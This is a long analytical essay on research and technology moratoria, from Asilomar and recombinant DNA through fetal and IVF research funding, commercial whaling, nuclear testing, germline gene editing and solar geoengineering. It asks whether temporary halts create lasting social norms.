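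In July 1974, a group of biologists chaired by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments and proposed the committee and the meeting that would end it. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975. Until then, they asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Berg had postponed an experiment of his own in 1971, after a colleague warned that it would put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*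 (Fredrickson, 1991), written by a former NIH director, describes these events.

About 150 scientists, 90 of them American, attended the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The scientists argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and outside regulation they might face, which in Fredrickson's account made them keener to reach their own agreement. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. By noon the next day, all but four or five participants had voted for it, although Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the recombinant DNA technique, protested that he had not seen the final wording.

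NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines, issued in July 1976, prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by presumed hazard. More hazardous experiments required a more secure laboratory, on a four-level scale, and a weaker host organism, on a three-level scale, so that anything that escaped would probably die. The moratorium was over, but NIH did not substantially relax these rules until the end of 1978.

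Nearly all the first members of NIH's recombinant DNA committee were scientists, but in late 1978 the government added people from outside science. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept it. By about 1982 local committees had taken over most of the remaining oversight, and the national committee turned to human gene therapy, reviewing proposed trials in public.

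NIH could punish grant-holders who broke its rules. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy using recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission, he lost research funding.

NIH (2019) replaced the committee with a panel on emerging biotechnologies in general. It later ended that panel too, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. A seven-month halt preceded a committee that lasted 44 years and rules that NIH was still using after 50 years. The halt may not have caused either, though, because scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider guidelines, without proposing to stop any work.

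### Did Asilomar earn trust?

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, makes the favourable case in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Biologists had raised a possible danger before anyone had shown harm, and Walters believes this made the public more confident that they would be frank in future. He contrasts them with the officials who gave false reassurance about contaminated blood and mad cow disease. He thinks Asilomar and the committee delayed research by two or three years at most. The main mistake, in his view, was that the 1976 guidelines included no clear process for revising them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

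Trust came slowly, and Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft laws and court cases after the conference. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop the riskier experiments for three months, later extended to seven, while a board of local residents studied them. The board's members did not work in the field, but they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists had and recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

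Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at the Asilomar conference "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes him and argues that the conference reduced genetic engineering to a problem of laboratory safety. Participants did not discuss who would own the technology, who would benefit from it, or what would happen when companies deliberately released modified organisms.

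Some of these omissions were deliberate. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that the biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but left him out. Stanford had also applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. Berg knew and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

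In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, the historian Susan Wright (2016) extends the criticism to the later rules, examining the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain. She attributes the fall mainly to the interests of researchers and industry, because scientists were still uncertain about the risks when governments relaxed the rules. Commercial pressure was strong by then, but there was also new evidence. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become dangerous. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so bacteria would rarely make working proteins from those genes.

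Jasanoff and her co-authors see the questions that Asilomar excluded as returning in the later fights over GM crops. This is hard to test, because the conference had the most influence in the United States, where GM crops met relatively little resistance, and Europeans in the late 1990s had other reasons for distrust, including mad cow disease. A broader conference in 1975 might have prepared governments better, but its participants would have been discussing crops that did not yet exist.

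Hurlbut returned to the subject in an article for the fiftieth anniversary, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. He accepts that self-regulation can win scientists public acquiescence in the short run but thinks it has ultimately produced distrust. Walters believes the opposite, and neither trend appears in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Since 1973 about 40 per cent have usually said they have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, with no lasting rise or fall after Asilomar. However, the question covers all of science, so it could easily miss a change in how people see geneticists.

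Other anniversary accounts differ mostly over the scientists' motives. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that insulin users should be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that most participants were excited about doing the work, although the dangers were the reason for the meeting. The blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), on Making Science Public, describes the conference as a public performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced restrictions on themselves before anyone else could impose them. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

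People who want to avoid outside regulation can still write sensible rules, so that motive does not discredit the guidelines. A better test is whether laboratories followed them. Yi's account of the race to make human insulin gives mixed evidence. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach on 4 February, kept working for several weeks, and then destroyed the clones. The guidelines changed how people worked even at Genentech, a private company they did not formally bind. Genentech built an artificial gene instead, partly because the guidelines were aimed at natural DNA, and won the race.

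Asilomar also affected institutions abroad. The European Molecular Biology Organization, a body of leading scientists, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces the organization's later role as a policy adviser in Europe partly to the conference.

### Fetal research and the Belmont Report

While Berg's group was preparing its letter, the US Congress was writing a moratorium on fetal research. The Supreme Court had legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, and opponents feared that researchers would treat planned abortions as an opportunity for harmful experiments. The National Research Act of 12 July 1974 barred the federal health department from conducting or funding most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion. The act also created a commission to study the ethics of research on people and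 gave the commission about four months from the start of its work to report on fetal research.

The legal ban ended automatically after ten months, when the commission submitted its recommendations on 21 May 1975. Congress did not have to vote again, and no official had to certify that the research was safe. The health department had added its own moratorium in August 1974, which it lifted a year later when it issued new rules. These rules allowed very little risk to a fetus unless the research was meant to help that fetus.

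The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects went on to examine psychosurgery and research on children and prisoners. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes the commission's work as still highly influential. Its best-known result is *The Belmont Report* (1979), whose three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these require researchers to obtain informed consent, weigh the risks against the benefits, and choose their subjects fairly. According to Duke University's guide to federal policy, the health department revised its regulations on this basis. More than a dozen other agencies adopted a common version in 1991.

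Congress created the commission mainly because of research scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which federal doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The moratorium gave the commission an urgent first task, but the commission would probably have written something like the Belmont Report even if Congress had never halted fetal research.

### The board that lapsed

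The rules that ended the department's halt on fetal research in August 1975 started another by barring federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. No such board was operating yet. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that new federal grants stopped that month and experiments virtually ceased.

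The department did not convene the board until 1978, the year the first IVF baby was born in England. In 1979, the board concluded that IVF research was an acceptable use of federal money. But the government disbanded the board in 1980, before it had approved any projects, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health policy. The regulations still required the board's approval, which no applicant could get, so there was a de facto moratorium on federal funding for IVF research.

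Officials promised to reinstate the board but never did. Congressman Ted Weiss called the situation a Catch-22 and blamed it for the low success rates of IVF (Los Angeles Times, 1989). An NIH official estimated that scientists would submit about 100 proposals a year if they were eligible. If NIH had funded a quarter of them, it would have supported about 325 projects over the 13 years before Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

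Even when an advisory panel existed, the government could ignore its advice. In March 1988 the health department suspended funding for research that transplanted tissue from aborted fetuses into patients, and asked a panel of experts for advice. The panel voted 18 to 3 that such research was acceptable with safeguards, and NIH's standing advisory committee agreed unanimously. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, still extended the moratorium indefinitely, and it lasted until President Clinton took office and lifted it in 1993. The Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) describes a decade in which the government, influenced by opposition to abortion, dismantled most of the public process for settling such questions.

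The federal government could fund embryo research for less than three years. An NIH panel proposed guidelines in 1994, but in 1996 Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which bars the health department from funding research that creates human embryos, destroys them, or exposes them to significant risk. The amendment is part of an annual spending law and would expire if not renewed, but Congress has renewed it every year.

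IVF continued without federal research money. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981 at a clinic in Virginia, and a large private industry followed. Critics argue that the funding halt left this industry to develop new techniques on paying patients, without the peer review and ethical conditions that come with federal grants. Oversight is light. Professional societies publish guidelines, and since 1992 federal law has required clinics to report success rates to the CDC, but there is no national licensing body. *The Impact of Federal Funding Cuts*, from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, criticizes the government's elimination of the CDC team that tracked fertility treatment.

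The halt is only part of the explanation. American states, not the federal government, regulate most medical practice, and legislators have avoided laws on embryos because any such law reopens the argument over abortion. Grant conditions would not have bound clinics that took no federal money. But many private companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines, which did not formally bind them either. If NIH had funded IVF research, it would at least have had its own experts and a set of standards for clinics to copy.

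### Britain's licensing authority

Britain created a strong regulator without a moratorium. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine IVF and embryo research. In 1984 the committee recommended a statutory licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos in the laboratory. Several members dissented on embryo research, and many in Parliament were hostile to it. A private member's bill to outlaw it passed an early vote in 1985 by 238 to 66 but ran out of time.

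The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and research projects while the government decided what to do. In 1990 Parliament passed a law creating the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which took over in 1991. It licenses and inspects every IVF clinic and embryo research project in the UK, public or private.

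The comparison with the United States is imperfect because abortion divided British politics less sharply and a British government with a majority can usually pass its bills. Still, British researchers kept working throughout the nine years between the start of the inquiry and the opening of the authority, so a country can create an oversight body without halting research. Voluntary licensing gave Parliament the time that a moratorium is usually meant to provide.

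### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission was already 36 years old when its members voted for a moratorium in 1982. A United Nations conference had called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling in 1972, but the commission, which then had 14 member governments, refused. The editorial *Whither Whaling?* explains that it preferred to regulate each species and stock separately. By 1982 the commission had grown, and many of the newer members had no whaling industry. They helped pass the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions.

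The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* records the decision to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. By 1990 at the latest, the commission would assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

The International Whaling Commission needs three quarters of the votes cast to change a catch limit, which in 1982 meant 24 out of 32. Ending the moratorium takes the same majority, so in a vote of that size any nine members could keep it in force. If between a quarter and three quarters of voting members favour whaling, the commission can neither impose a moratorium nor lift one, and the existing rule stays in place.

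The commission's scientists produced a formula for setting new limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a safe catch from surveys of whale numbers and records of past hunting. The limit is lower when the surveys are less certain, and zero for any stock below 54 per cent of its original size. The scientists tested the formula in computer simulations of a century of whaling, including cases in which the survey figures were badly wrong. By 1990 they had also estimated that the Southern Hemisphere had about 760,000 minke whales, a relatively small species.

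The International Whaling Commission (1994) recalled in a resolution that it had promised an assessment and, two years earlier, had accepted the formula's specification. But it did not put the formula into use, because it first wanted rules for inspectors and observers on whaling ships. Its annual report for 1999 lists these rules as still unfinished. The negotiations collapsed in 2006. A 2010 compromise that would have allowed limited hunting also failed, amid opposition from groups that included some far removed from the industry, such as the California Coastal Commission.

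Whaling governments say the majority on the International Whaling Commission broke its word. They argue that the moratorium was meant to allow time for better science, and that the majority found another reason to wait once the science was done. Some members, including Australia and Britain, said openly that they would oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were. Philip Hammond, who chaired the commission's scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because governments kept setting aside the committee's unanimous advice.

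Opponents of whaling reply that the whalers acted in bad faith first. Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 whales that they never reported, and the fraud came to light in the early 1990s, so there was good reason to demand observers. *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal protection newspaper *Animal People*, objects that Japan and Norway killed minke whales for "research" and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research.

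The 1982 wording partly supports each side. The commission had promised to consider new catch limits, and it did, but it had never promised to adopt any. The commission's summary, *The 'moratorium'*, gives two reasons for the original decision: governments could not agree on catch limits because the science was uncertain, and they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better surveys could settle only the first disagreement.

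Because of the deadlock, the commission lost its authority over the remaining whalers. Norway, which was exempt under the treaty because it had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial hunting in 1993. It had already joined Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in a separate North Atlantic organisation, which the Los Angeles Times (1992) described as a rival bloc. In September 2018 the commission's members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial hunting in its own waters the next day. Norway, Iceland and Japan now set their own commercial catch limits.

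The outcome has been much better for whales. Commercial hunters killed more than 10,000 a year in the early 1980s and have killed about 1,000 or fewer in recent years, partly because demand for the meat has fallen. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the International Whaling Commission, which its opponents had sought for decades. Before it adopted the moratorium in 1982, the commission had been a poor regulator and had let its members hunt several species close to extinction. The moratorium weakened its role in managing whaling, though many members no longer wanted it to have that role.

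### Who had the power to end the halt?

The American and whaling moratoria differed in the authority that they gave to the people doing the work.

| Halt | Who had the task | Deadline | Power to end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists at a planned conference | Early 1975 | They could agree to resume |
| Fetal research, 1974 | A national commission | About four months after it began work | Its report ended the legal ban automatically |
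| Funding of IVF research, 1975 | An ethics board | None | It could clear projects for funding, but only while it existed |
| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | An expert panel | None in law | Advice only |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | The commission's scientific committee | 1990 | Advice only, with a three-quarters vote needed |

The whaling commission had a deadline, and its scientists had done much of their work by then, but nothing followed automatically when it passed. What happened if governments did nothing seems to have mattered more than whether there was a deadline. Once the fetal research commission had reported, the ban would end unless Congress acted, whereas the halts on IVF and whaling would continue until governments acted. That suited anyone who wanted a permanent ban but could not or would not pass one openly.

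The subject of the halt mattered too. Few people in 1975 opposed recombinant DNA research on principle, so evidence about safety could satisfy most critics. Embryo research and whaling offended many people's moral beliefs whatever the evidence showed. Yet fetal research was just as divisive, and its legal ban ended within a year. This is the best evidence here that a moratorium's design can make a difference, although it is only one case. Congress could also have passed a new ban if it had disliked the commission's report, as it later did with embryo research.

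A moratorium that ends automatically has a drawback. The fetal research ban would have ended even if the commission had written a careless report, so legislators had to trust the commission's members before knowing what they would recommend.

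## Can a temporary halt become a lasting social norm?

People can keep observing a moratorium after it legally ends. If the practice has come to seem wrong, scientists do not propose it, funders do not pay for it, and officials do not want to be the first to approve it.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how such norms arise. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for people or states of a certain kind. A few campaigners begin by arguing for a standard that most governments find strange or inconvenient. If they win over enough countries, the standard spreads rapidly, because other governments want to look respectable even when few of their own citizens care. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of the world's states. For example, about 60 states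 supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Many norms never reach the final stage, internalisation, when people stop debating the rule and follow it out of habit, helped by professional training and official routine. Women's suffrage has reached this stage in democracies, where few people still argue about whether women should vote.

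A ban is a rule with a penalty, and the people who made it can repeal it or allow exceptions. A taboo is a norm so strong that even considering the forbidden act looks suspect. No vote can repeal it, and anyone who proposes an exception risks their reputation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of an oil executive who would look like a villain for paying to spray sunlight-blocking particles into the upper atmosphere. Nina Tannenwald, who studied why no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, argues that American officials came to see them as different in kind from other bombs.

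### What would show that a moratorium caused a norm?

Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 from a banned experiment, but expects a legal penalty of 7 and a loss of standing of 5. It obeys the ban because the combined loss of 12 exceeds the gain. When the ban ends, only the loss of standing remains, so the laboratory resumes work. If the halt has meanwhile raised that loss to 11, it outweighs the gain by itself, and the laboratory does not resume. But if it had been 11 from the start, the law was never needed, and the moratorium only expressed a norm that people already held.

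While the ban lasts, all three laboratories look the same because none of them runs the experiment. Better evidence comes from places the law does not reach, or from the years after it ends, provided someone still has something to gain from running the experiment. To attribute a norm to the moratorium, a researcher would also need to show that disapproval rose during the halt and rose less in places without one. How violators behave is also evidence, because people who break a rule that others take seriously tend to hide it, deny it or make excuses.

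Cost is the main rival to social norms as an explanation for lasting restraint. In a Verfassungsblog article, Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments or inventors dropped or delayed, and attributes only a few of these cases to treaties, public pressure or real concern about risks. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and bureaucratic infighting slowed India's first nuclear weapons programme. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This restraint needed no enforcement, but it came from fear of a nonexistent penalty, not from a norm.

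### Nuclear testing

The campaign against nuclear tests began before any government stopped testing. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt. The moratorium of 1958 was therefore partly a response to a norm that campaigners were already promoting.

The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 did not make the norm against testing strong enough to last. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history,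 about 50 megatons. Governments carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with 116 in 1958, when they were hurrying to finish tests before the halt.

The collapse left distrust, and in March 1962 President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Yet in June 1963 he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and in August the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the governments carried them out. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) attributes 2,055 tests to eight countries, and more than two thirds of these came after the treaty.

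The treaty does seem to have strengthened a narrower norm against tests that spread fallout. France and China never signed it, but France moved its tests underground after 1974, when Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Both stopped atmospheric testing although no treaty required them to, but they gave up little because they could still test underground.

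The present halt in nuclear testing dates from the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly and President Clinton extended. France also paused in 1992, but resumed in 1995 for what it called a final series. Protesters boycotted French wine, a response that underground tests had not provoked three decades earlier. The government stopped after six of the eight planned tests.

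In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid every nuclear explosion. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, 179 countries have ratified it. It is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it, and some, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By number of ratifications alone, the norm passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point long ago, but they add that some states matter more than others.

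No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 that gap became the longest since 1945, passing the one between Pakistan's last test in 1998 and North Korea's first in 2006.

#### Keeping warheads without exploding them

The United States has made it easier for itself to refrain from nuclear test explosions by finding other ways to check its weapons. In subcritical experiments in Nevada, engineers compress plutonium with chemical explosives to see how the metal behaves without a nuclear explosion. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. This chain reaction sustains itself only if each split causes at least one more on average. The experiments stay below that threshold, so the reaction dies out.

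Scientists combine these results with records of old tests, computer simulations and laser experiments that briefly recreate conditions inside a warhead. Every year the directors of the weapons laboratories tell the president whether the stockpile needs an explosive test, and so far none has asked for one. The work also preserves some of the tacit knowledge that designers feared losing, although nobody who joined after 1992 has seen one of their own designs explode. In fiscal 2024, Congress provided about $19 billion for nuclear weapons work, including rebuilding warheads and factories.

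This programme makes it harder to attribute the halt in testing to a norm. American governments may have refrained simply because they had little to learn from testing.

#### The threats of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the nuclear testing, and that later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order. A week after Trump's order, President Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests.

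In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that Trump had been serious. He denied any plan to return to huge atmospheric explosions and accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that his evidence was a small seismic event near China's test site on 22 June 2020. American officials put the alleged explosion at ten tonnes of TNT, according to the Romanian news report *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino* (HotNews.ro). The test ban treaty's monitoring organisation detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, fifty times the alleged size. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence either way. China called the accusation a lie.

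Better detection might settle the next dispute. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American warheads, said the explosion would help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the charge sat in a large cavity about 300 metres down, to imitate how a country might muffle a test, and that Washington had still not said whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

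Russia's position has barely changed. In November 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged all nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria, but he thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests and said Russia would have to respond to any (ABC Color, *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*, 2026). Days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps to limit weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), though American and Chinese officials had been meeting quietly about the testing allegations.

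Each government describes a return to testing as a reply to another's, which suggests that going first would be embarrassing. But a government that had internalised the norm would not make its restraint depend on a rival's. The United States also has a selfish reason to hold back. It has carried out 1,030 tests and China only 45, and the experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that a general resumption would give other countries a chance to catch up. The norm against testing is real, but it seems to be stuck between rapid spread and internalisation, and it would probably not survive one openly declared test by a major power.

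### Editing genes that children inherit

People opposed editing inherited genes before there was a practical way to do it. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, forbids medical interventions meant to change the genes of a patient's descendants. After CRISPR made editing far easier, two groups of scientists called for restraint in March 2015. One group, writing in *Nature*, wanted researchers to stop editing embryos even in the laboratory. The other, writing in *Science*, wanted only to discourage attempts to produce children with edited genes. An international summit that December took the milder position, calling clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

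In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked in secret until shortly before the announcement, evidently because he expected trouble. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him within about a day, his university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China's earlier guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos without setting clear penalties, but the violation led the country to make them a crime by 2021. Opponents of germline editing have cited the case ever since.

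In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* a global moratorium on clinical uses of human germline editing. They included Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar meeting, and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Each government would promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

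Governments never adopted the proposed five-year moratorium, which would have ended in 2024. Yet no scientist is known to have produced another gene-edited child since He Jiankui's experiment, which led to three births. This restraint cannot be a lasting effect of a moratorium that never took effect. When three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year halt in May 2025, they too were defending a norm that already existed.

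That norm has not yet been seriously tested. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts 70 countries with laws against the practice, but until recently the technique was also too crude for a responsible clinic to want to use it. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and in embryos it has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. Two studies published in 2026 instead used base editing, which can change a single letter of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a non-starter, but that the new work restored the possibility of using it in medicine.

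Companies are also interested in editing embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, and describes a June 2025 meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, some of whom wanted smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics. Her team is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases. She hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

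Tie still has to contend with the stigma. For security reasons, she asked NPR not to reveal where her laboratory is, and she stresses that the company only wants to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, does not believe such companies and thinks their real business is improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, worries that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set the field back. If Lovell-Badge is right, another scandal like He Jiankui's could keep the practice taboo even after the evidence for its safety had improved.

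The rule against producing edited children has held, and He Jiankui's violation strengthened it for some years. The belief that nobody should ever produce them is weakening, at least among scientists and investors. But the 2015 consensus included a condition about safety, so a scientist who changes her mind because the tools improve is still applying the norm. The consensus also required public agreement, which is harder to obtain and which a company's laboratory results cannot provide. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises government agencies and companies, fears that clinics in loosely regulated countries will offer embryo editing before either condition is met.

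### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a few years.

Climate scientists long avoided the subject of solar geoengineering. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) quotes Jessica Wan, a climate scientist in California, who says it was "pretty taboo" because people thought it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo, after which the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years, from a very low base. Other accounts credit Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who called for research in 2006.

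In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed to a non-binding moratorium on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. They exempted small scientific studies in controlled settings, but opponents have still stopped several small outdoor experiments. In 2012 British researchers dropped a plan to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, after objections from campaigners and a dispute over a patent application. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test a balloon's equipment over northern Sweden, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several environmental groups protested. The project's advisory committee recommended against the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

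Neither flight would have released any reflective particles, so physical danger cannot explain the opposition. Opponents objected to what the experiments might lead to. The stigma therefore extended to work that the moratorium had exempted, so the moratorium is unlikely to have created that stigma. Researchers have completed only two outdoor aerosol releases since 2008, in Russia and Britain, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*.

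Some people think restraint on solar geoengineering is wise. Church (2026), writing for the Center for International Environmental Law in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, argues that nobody can learn the effects on the climate without a long, large-scale deployment, which would mean experimenting on the whole planet. She argues that small experiments produce little knowledge but make the technology seem normal and create a group of researchers and companies with an interest in continuing. The Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026, but Church wants a permanent ban. She criticises a United Nations Environment Programme paper of May 2026 for asking for more research after concluding that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable solution.

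AI Impacts points out that opponents of experiments say nobody has shown solar geoengineering to be safe, but evidence is lacking partly because these opponents have stopped the experiments. Dakota Gruener, whose organisation promotes research in the field, has catalogued the gaps in the evidence, and *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) mentions a disagreement by a factor of two about basic aerosol physics. Small releases could help answer such questions, including how particles grow and clump together. They could not show what would happen to the monsoon, so Church is partly right. But even a government that wanted to reject the technology for good would benefit from knowing the physics. Survey experiments have mostly found that people who hear about solar geoengineering remain just as willing to cut emissions, although oil companies and governments may react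 differently.

The restraint has also been very uneven. It worked on universities, which have advisory committees and reputations to protect, but not on some companies. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022 and reports 213 so far, too few to affect the climate. Mexico responded with a ban. Another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million. A norm that works only through reputation can leave a field to people who don't care what others think, which is probably the strongest argument against extending it to supervised research.

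British policy now separates research on solar radiation modification from its use. The government opposes deployment, but a funding body it sponsors will support five small outdoor experiments, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, Parliament's science office. People in the field still show some caution about publicity. Researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland in November 2026 to discuss the field, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

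### When a norm helps and when it blocks a restart

A lasting norm is most useful where the practice is dangerous and inspectors cannot detect every violation. Monitors may miss a nuclear test with a yield of ten tonnes, and no agency can watch every fertility clinic in the world. People who would be ashamed to break the rule, or whose colleagues would report them, need less monitoring.

It also helps if the norm forbids the dangerous act but leaves people free to study it. Weapons scientists can run subcritical experiments, and geneticists can edit embryos that will never become children. Both groups can therefore find out whether the danger has changed, and Clark's change of mind shows that such findings can shift opinion. Outdoor geoengineering researchers lost much of that freedom, which reduced option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

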